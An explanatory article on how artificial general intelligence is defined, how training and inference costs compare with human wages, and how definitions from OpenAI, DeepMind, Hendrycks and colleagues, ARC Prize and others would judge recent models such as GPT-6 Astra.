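# Defining artificial general intelligence, and whether it would first appear as a very expensive, compute-heavy system

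## AGI, computation and price: the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. "General" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing, such as a chess engine, which can beat any human player but cannot write a letter. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition: a hypothetical system that would do at least as well as people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR notes that definitions vary, and the exact threshold is in dispute.

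Most definitions of AGI do not include cost. Suppose a company built a system that could do nearly any office job as well as a competent person, but it cost $1,000 an hour to run. It would be AGI under most definitions, but few firms would use it in place of their staff. People who argue about when AGI will arrive often fail to distinguish between whether such a system can exist and whether anyone can afford to use it.

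### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns the arms race that might follow if countries could build weapons with self-replicating machines. It discusses AI only late on, as another way to automate arms production. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant systems that match or outdo the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His test was whether a machine could replace a person in work such as running a mine or planning a battle. The machine did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

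Gubrud also mentioned price in the same passage, though not in the definition. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, he expected computers to overtake brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades. He was referring to raw computing power per dollar, not the cost of doing a particular job.

The term came into general use by another route, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a title. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred "Strong AI", but that implied existing programs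 were weak, and philosophers already used the term in debating whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel also had doubts about "general", since no real system will ever be good at everything.

The dates are slightly uncertain. Goertzel puts Legg's suggestion at "2002 or so" and the book at 2005, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives 2001 and 2007. Legg co-wrote that paper, so both versions come from people who were there. According to Burnell and colleagues, Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel recalls learning of it only a few years afterwards. The book's description of AGI put more weight on learning than Gubrud's had. It said an AGI should be able to learn to solve problems unknown to it when its makers built it. The description did not mention price either.

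The term "AGI" has become looser with use. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed a room of reporters to the "AGI era". When one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman answered that AGI was now more a concept of mission, or of spirit, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

### Training and inference

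Today's debate centres on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Since computer code and commands are also text, a model can write software or operate a computer as well as hold a conversation. A model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers. Training means finding good values for those numbers, and inference means running the finished model to get an answer.

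Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) divides a model's life into three stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous stock of documents. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people or other programs judge to be good. In deployment, customers use the model. Training compute is the computation used in the first two stages. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ord cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computation used in pre-training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024.

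Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it handles a request. Unlike training compute, it can differ from one request to the next. In Ord's example, a user might use 1,000 times as much inference compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question. Developers also run some inference during training, to have a model generate practice material for itself or its successor. That inference counts as training compute here because the developer pays for it once.

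When payment falls due makes a large difference to the economics. A developer pays for training a single time, and the result is a file that its owner can copy for almost nothing. Gubrud had this in view in 1997, when he pointed out that a machine mind needs no 20-year education for each new copy. But every copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it works. If *T* is what the training cost, *N* is the number of tasks that all customers together ever give the model, and *c* is the cost of the inference for one task, then

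average cost per task = *T*/*N* + *c*

Suppose training costs $1 billion, customers bring 10 billion tasks, and inference costs five cents per task. Training then adds ten cents to each task, for a total of 15 cents. If customers bring twice as many tasks, training adds only five cents to each, while inference still costs five cents. If the developer then uses 100 times as much inference per task to get much better answers, inference costs $5 per task, and the average cost can't fall below that however many customers there are.

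Software companies have long profited from the *T*/*N* term, because writing a program is expensive but serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Ord observes that selling language models has been much like this, and that heavier use of inference would change it. Chips are a constraint as well as money. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

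Training and inference costs are partly linked, because a bigger model usually costs more to train and to run. But a developer who spends an extra billion dollars on training can hope to spread that cost across all of the model's users, whereas a customer who wants a hundred times more inference on one problem has to pay for all of it.

### Tokens and what they cost

Companies sell inference by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Sellers quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output, the tokens a model writes, than for input, the tokens it reads. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the rate for that kind and adding the results.

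In November 2026 the two leading American models cost the same, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic lists this price on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, and the programmer Simon Willison, who tracks model prices on his blog, gives it for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

A customer who asks GPT-6.2 Astra to summarize a 30,000-word document in 1,500 words sends about 40,000 input tokens, which cost 32 cents. The summary is 2,000 output tokens, which cost eight cents. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI counts this reasoning as output even though the customer never sees it. If the model writes 18,000 tokens of reasoning, the output comes to 20,000 tokens and costs 80 cents. The whole job then costs $1.12, and the summary accounts for less than a tenth of that.

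Hidden reasoning is one reason the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a task. Willison gives every new model the same request, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and records the charge. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost about 12 cents at the "high" effort setting, 18 cents at the next setting up and 89 cents at the maximum. The price per token was the same each time, so nearly all of the difference must come from the number of tokens, which rose from roughly 3,000 at "high" to 22,000 at the maximum.

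He also gives figures for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, whose tokens cost more, at $10 and $50 per million. At the "high" setting, the cost of the pelican fell from 18 cents to 12 with the new version. At the maximum setting it rose about 40%, from 63 cents to 89, although each token cost a fifth less. One whimsical prompt is too little to support a general rule, but it shows that a task can cost more even when token prices fall.

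Prices also differ widely between models from the same company. In a September 2026 OpenAI price list, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50 per million tokens, while the small GPT-6 Luna costs 10 and 50 cents, a hundredfold difference. A figure for what "AI" costs per task is therefore of little use without knowing which model did the task and at what setting.

### The cost ratio

To compare AI with human labour, one needs a number that refers to the finished task. The cost ratio is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it:

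cost ratio = cost with AI / cost with a person

Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours at $120 an hour, so the human cost is $240. If an AI system can do the same task for $600, the cost ratio is 600/240, or 2.5. When the ratio is above 1, the AI is *overpriced*, meaning it can do the task but costs more than paying a competent person to do it. When the ratio is 1, which here means the AI costs $240, the two are at *cost parity*.

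A $600 charge is 600 times the cost of a one-dollar summary. At $40 per million output tokens, and ignoring input, it buys 15 million tokens, or about 11 million words. No engineer would read that much, but a system can use it all if it tries many approaches to a problem and discards most of them, and so can a group of models that work in parallel and check each other's results.

The ratio varies by task, even for the same system. A model might translate a contract for a hundredth of a translator's fee but cost more than a programmer to find a fault in a large program. The ratio can be calculated only if the AI can do the task. If a system fails however much computation its user buys, the obstacle is ability, not cost. If it succeeds only some of the time, its cost should include the failed attempts and the pay of whoever has to check the work. A $600 attempt that succeeds half the time comes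 to about $1,200 per success, which doubles the ratio in the example to 5.

An overpriced system can still be useful. A firm might sensibly pay $600 for $240 worth of work if it needs the result tonight or cannot find an engineer. Customers already pay extra for speed. Anthropic charges double the normal token price for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times faster. But a firm cannot save money by replacing people with a system whose ratio is above 1.

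### Ability before affordability

The thesis is that the first system able to do most of what skilled people do may cost more than employing those people, because it relies on large amounts of computation for every task. AGI could then exist before it is cheaper than human labor.

Ord presents this as a possibility, in contrast to an older expectation that the first human-level systems would cost much less than human labour as long as progress came from pre-training. Their owners could then deploy them immediately at a large profit and spend the profit on chips to run more copies. Inference scaling changes this expectation because each tenfold increase in computation per task may raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times. After two such increases, a system that would have had a cost ratio of 0.05 could have a ratio of 5. Ord had made the same argument some months earlier in Forethought's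 *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), where he explicitly applied it to AGI.

Ord concedes that a first "human-level" system is hard to define. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it may never pass the human level at one identifiable moment. He suggests asking, for each job, whether the first system to do it better than people costs more or less than the wages for that job. A period when AI costs more than human workers could then occur in some occupations but not others.

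It could also explain some disagreements about dates. Two forecasters who hold the same view of the technology may give different dates for AGI, such as 2028 for a system that works at any price and 2033 for one that costs less than a salary.

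## How AGI is defined, and why the definitions disagree

Forecasters may also give different dates because they have different abilities in mind. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists six definitions of AGI, two of them from OpenAI, and calls the list very incomplete. The choice of definition matters because the abilities of current systems are uneven, or "jagged" as researchers call it, so a system can meet one definition and clearly miss another. Toner points out that if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler and then a PhD graduate, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

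### Paid work

OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition doesn't require a theory of intelligence, only a comparison of how well machines and people do the jobs that employers pay for. Like most definitions of AGI, it sets no limit on what the system can cost.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. People are paid to look after somebody else's elderly father but usually not their own, though the skills are the same. The threshold could also move without any change in the machine. If AI made translation almost free, translation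 would become a smaller part of the economy, and being good at it would count for less. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, reaching "most" would be much harder for a program without a body.

OpenAI has used another definition as well, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, and smarter at what.

Testing the charter's definition requires choosing a sample of work, and there is no agreement on how to choose it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they wanted the fields where the best models will matter most, and they think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. That is reasonable for tracking the most advanced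 models, but share of the economy is what matters for the charter's definition.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch AI researchers Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried a more direct test. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of human work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the scoring guide, but a person may still need to redo a report with that score.

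Reliability also matters to an employer. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. The charter does not specify what success rate "outperform" requires.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives a stricter version of the economic definition, in which AI counts as AGI if one would rather hire it than a person for almost any job. Todd thinks AI clearly hasn't reached this. Some people reply that the raw intelligence already exists and only needs the right software around it. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that if the missing part is the software, nobody has built AGI yet.

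### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A chess engine, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists the six performance levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, Expert means the top 10%, and Virtuoso means the top 1%. The framework put the chatbots of 2023 at the Emerging level of general AI, so AGI in its weakest sense already existed then.

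Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues define AGI only by what a system can do. They set aside definitions that require a machine to work like a brain, and definitions that require consciousness, because scientists have no agreed way to test for it.

The levels don't come with a test, and a system's level depends heavily on which tasks one includes. "Most" tasks and "all" tasks are also very different standards. In Toner's list, Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires all the cognitive capabilities people have.

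In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to do the measuring. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give an AI system a range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that the answers could not have been in its training data. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty.

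Burnell and colleagues do not add the ten results together or set a pass mark. They write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

The two DeepMind schemes also compare AI with different groups of people. The levels refer to skilled adults, whereas the sample for the profiles would represent all adults who have finished secondary school. An AI system could draft a contract better than half of the people in that sample and still do it worse than nearly every lawyer. A system could therefore beat the median person in all ten faculties and still be unable to replace anyone in a skilled profession.

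The profile is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them.

They would also count any tools and software that come with a model as part of the system being tested, since people use them together. They admit that this makes the same model appear more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

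### Tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does give a single number. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds intelligence tests. Psychologists developed this theory over decades by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into many narrow ones.

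The paper adapts the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. The tasks range from predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to recalling the gist of a story after a delay. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
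| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, which in a person would be severe amnesia.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. They measure what well-educated people can commonly do, leaving out specialist knowledge and physical skills, and they don't present the score as a forecast of automation. A system that scores 100% might still be unable to do an actuary's job, while one that scores 85% might do a great deal of paid work if it lost the other 15% on hearing and mental speed.

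The choice of equal weights makes hearing count as much as reasoning. A deeper problem is that human tests rely on a pattern that may not hold for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, so a short test can reveal a good deal about a person. But you couldn't tell from GPT-5's ability to solve equations whether it would remember them the next day.

### What an average hides

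Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to combining the ten scores with an ordinary average, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. In both people and machines, abilities depend on each other, so one very weak ability can hold back the whole system.

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 1% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, adds the scores and divides by ten:

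arithmetic mean = (9 × 90 + 1) / 10 = 81.1%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (90<sup>9</sup> × 1)<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 57.4%

The first figure suggests a system four-fifths of the way to AGI. The second is much lower because it is a product, and a single very small factor makes the result small.

The choice of mean also affects what looks like progress. Suppose the developers can either raise one of the strong domains from 90% to 99% or raise the weak one from 1% to 10%. Either change adds 0.9 points to the arithmetic mean. The first raises the geometric mean by about half a point, and the second raises it by about 15 points.

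Both means belong to one family, which Fourati writes with an exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>,

AGI<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce more sharply, and the system in the example gets 9.1%. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, here 1%. The same ten scores can therefore yield anything from 81% to 1%, depending on how much high scores can offset low ones.

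Fourati proposes averaging the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. With the geometric mean alone, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 16%. The 58% is based on Fourati's copy of the profile, which gives a score one point higher than the original.

That 16% depends partly on how Fourati handles a score of zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but a number ten times smaller would have turned 16% into about 13%. He also cites as support that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% its strongest version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved isn't comparable to a percentage of human faculties.

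The objection still holds, and Fourati notes that Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the bottleneck problem. It affects how we measure the distance to AGI but not the threshold, because a system that scores 100% in every domain scores 100% under every formula. No formula can show which gaps would make a system fail, because that depends on the work. A system that stores no memories can translate a contract well, but it would struggle in the second week of a job that relied on what it should have learned in the first.

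### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI by how well a system learns. Toner lists his definition as a system that can efficiently pick up new skills outside its training data. The definition rests on the idea that a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training examples, so you can't tell much from the skill alone about how the system would handle something new.

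The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, asks for a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes its latest test, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a player that completes a level only after a thousand random moves does badly.

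ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines. In September 2026, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for each game to track objects and plans.

Still, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and "any skill a human can" covers far more than games. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test measures one part of AGI: fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency.

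Whether a system learns "efficiently" also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize counts actions within the game, and by that measure Astra learns faster than people do. Counting electricity, or everything the learner had read before the game began, might favour the human. Building up knowledge from one task to the next is also a large part of what people mean by learning, and Huxiu objects that Astra doesn't do this because it throws its notation away after each task.

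The surrounding software also made a big difference here. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard setup. Burnell and colleagues would test whatever system people use, which would favour the higher score.

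### One model, many verdicts

Astra's release produced the most prominent claims so far that AGI exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made several statements of varying strength, including a welcome to the "AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will say, and it could come true without agreement on what the threshold is.

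Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," without mentioning a definition. It was at least his third such announcement, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). He made the previous one in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AI had reached this point, and added that nobody had said the company must stay that valuable.

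The billion-dollar company is a much narrower test than the usual definitions, but somebody could pass it in public. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that such a business remains hypothetical until someone sees one. Smaller trials have gone badly. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

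Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to make the announcement, which he did, since Astra trained on Nvidia's chips. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that Huang was wrong. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

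Four days later, the AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society starts from the premise that no test for AGI is generally accepted. Its paper compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs that people do.

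The results it collects are strong but very uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions.

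The society also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check.

The comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* presented the tasks in December 2024 as the terms of a bet. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, provided the successes don't come from ten separate systems.

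Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours

Two need an expert:

- write a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description

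The remaining four are at the limit of what anybody can do:

- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Only six tasks are below the top group, so a system needs at least two of the four in that group to reach eight. Most well-educated adults could not do any of those four. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems fair. Forrester also notes that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a way to make that definition's "well-educated adult" concrete, but the bet is ten months older than the definition and sets a higher standard. Eight successes would be very convincing evidence that AGI exists, but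 failing to reach eight would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

The table sets out where Astra stands under each definition.

| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 65% of the scoring guide on Epoch's own work | Not on this evidence |
| Competent or better across many tasks (DeepMind, 2023) | High but uneven test scores, with no ranking against skilled adults | Unclear |
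| Profile of ten faculties (DeepMind, 2026) | Good tests missing for several faculties | Nobody can say yet |
| 100% on a battery of human tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The paper's latest score is 57%, for GPT-5 | Unknown |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels | For these games only |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | The bet runs to the end of 2027 | Undecided |
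| Builds a $1 billion company (Fridman and Huang) | No such company | No |

Some of the sceptics claimed more than this evidence supports. Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but he gave no example. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6, an older model, as it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. Johnson argues that no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge Astra by, and so does not believe that it is AGI. That argument applies equally to the claim that Astra is not AGI.

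OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, and judgments of how close they are to AGI have shifted a little. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) judged in November that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer, which leaves out most whole jobs. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked the model to start a business. It considered 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before bidding opened, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to prepare the first issues. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before launch, partly because he feared it would charge customers for something poor.

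Most of the faults he found were lapses in taste. When he asked for a website based on a famous literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. He had to point out each problem, and Fable then fixed it within minutes.

Epoch's results were less favorable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on Epoch's tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This doesn't really contradict Mollick, because he asked how the model compares with experts across many separate tasks, while Hong asked whether it would be good enough as a colleague.

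### Incoherent, or only vague?

Some researchers conclude that AGI is a bad concept. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) declines to define the term because its meaning is so contested, and recommends that researchers pursue more specific and more varied goals. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it isn't obvious when somebody has built AGI because it marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives nobody a reason to act. Huxiu also starts from the idea that something so momentous should be obvious, but concludes that AGI can't have arrived yet, because its arrival would have ended the argument.

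Both arguments rest on the false assumption that a momentous change must be easy to date. Industrialization changed Britain enormously, but nobody can name the year in which Britain became an industrial country.

Alternatively, the concept may simply be vague, which causes trouble only near the boundary. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared this to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago does not need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, because every answer means heading west. The question becomes difficult only in the last hour or so. Toner similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, a rough idea of something much more general was good enough. She thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

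The pattern of disagreement fits this account better. If the concept were incoherent, people should be confused about every kind of system, but the hard cases are all recent. Nobody thinks that a spam filter is AGI, and a system that could do every job better than any person, and learn new ones as quickly, would satisfy every definition in the table. People disagree about the systems in between, even when they appeal to the term's history. *AGI is Here* relies on the old contrast with narrow AI, and any modern chatbot counts as general by that standard. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that such claims depend on changing what AGI has historically meant.

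The driving comparison leaves out that one AI system can be ahead of another in some abilities and behind in others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores from Epoch's index of capabilities, where higher is better. Astra has a record 170 for mathematics, but its 164 for software engineering is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Which is closer to AGI depends on what one wants it for. More precise wording would not settle this, because the definitions measure different things.

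Toner would drop the term "AGI" and name the milestone that matters in each case, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Some of her alternatives are no more precise than "AGI". For example, "as adaptable as humans" raises all the difficulties of Chollet's definition. But it is sensible to choose a definition that suits the question, and economic definitions are the most useful for comparing costs, because the price of a finished piece of work can be compared with a wage, which isn't possible for a score of 57% on a psychological test.

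## Definitions that include a price

Some definitions make that comparison with a wage part of the threshold. Under these definitions, a system that can do everything a skilled person does is not AGI if it costs too much to run. The definitions differ in how cheap the system has to be and which costs they count, so a system could satisfy one years before another.

### Human cost or less

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, launched an essay contest on AI risk. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defined AGI as something like AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less".

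Under this definition, training the system for a task has to be affordable, and doing the task has to cost about as much as paying a person to do it, or less. A system that needed a $50 million training run to learn bookkeeping would fail, even if it then kept the books for almost nothing. The word "roughly" leaves some room, so a system that cost 1.1 times as much as a person would presumably pass, but one that cost 20 times as much wouldn't.

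The best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, set a stricter condition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, ignoring jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the milestone could arrive before any firm had bought such a machine. Because the definition covers every task, the machine must cost less than a person even where its advantage is smallest, and it would probably be far cheaper on most other tasks.

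The same sentence appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of 352 researchers. It explains that the definition includes cost because machines doing all tasks more cost-effectively than people would have profound social consequences. An older questionnaire, from 2012 and 2013, defined high-level machine intelligence without a price. As reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), it required a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A very expensive machine could meet that definition and fail the definition that includes cost, so the predicted dates from the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

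Citations can also omit the price condition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, cites the AI Impacts survey for an AGI date but paraphrases the milestone as "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task". The researchers surveyed may not have paid much attention to the price either. The 2017 survey also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave dates many decades later than they did for every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the respondents can't have applied the definitions very literally.

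In their Open Philanthropy contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took the contest's price condition, "roughly human cost or less", to mean $25 for the work a person does in an hour. The $25 has to cover inference, a share of the training cost, and a robot body if the work needs one. They also understood the contest to require that the systems already be in use on a large scale. They call a system that meets all these conditions "transformative AGI", to distinguish it from "expensive superhuman AGI" and from AI that is cheap but uneven.

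Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' definition excludes AI agents as intelligent as people that advise governments, write best-selling books and publish well-cited scientific papers, but need outsized amounts of computation. Many people would call those agents AGI. The definition also excludes robots that can do most manual work but cost too much to replace low-wage workers. Of the ten steps that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought necessary, they considered the fall in running costs the least likely.

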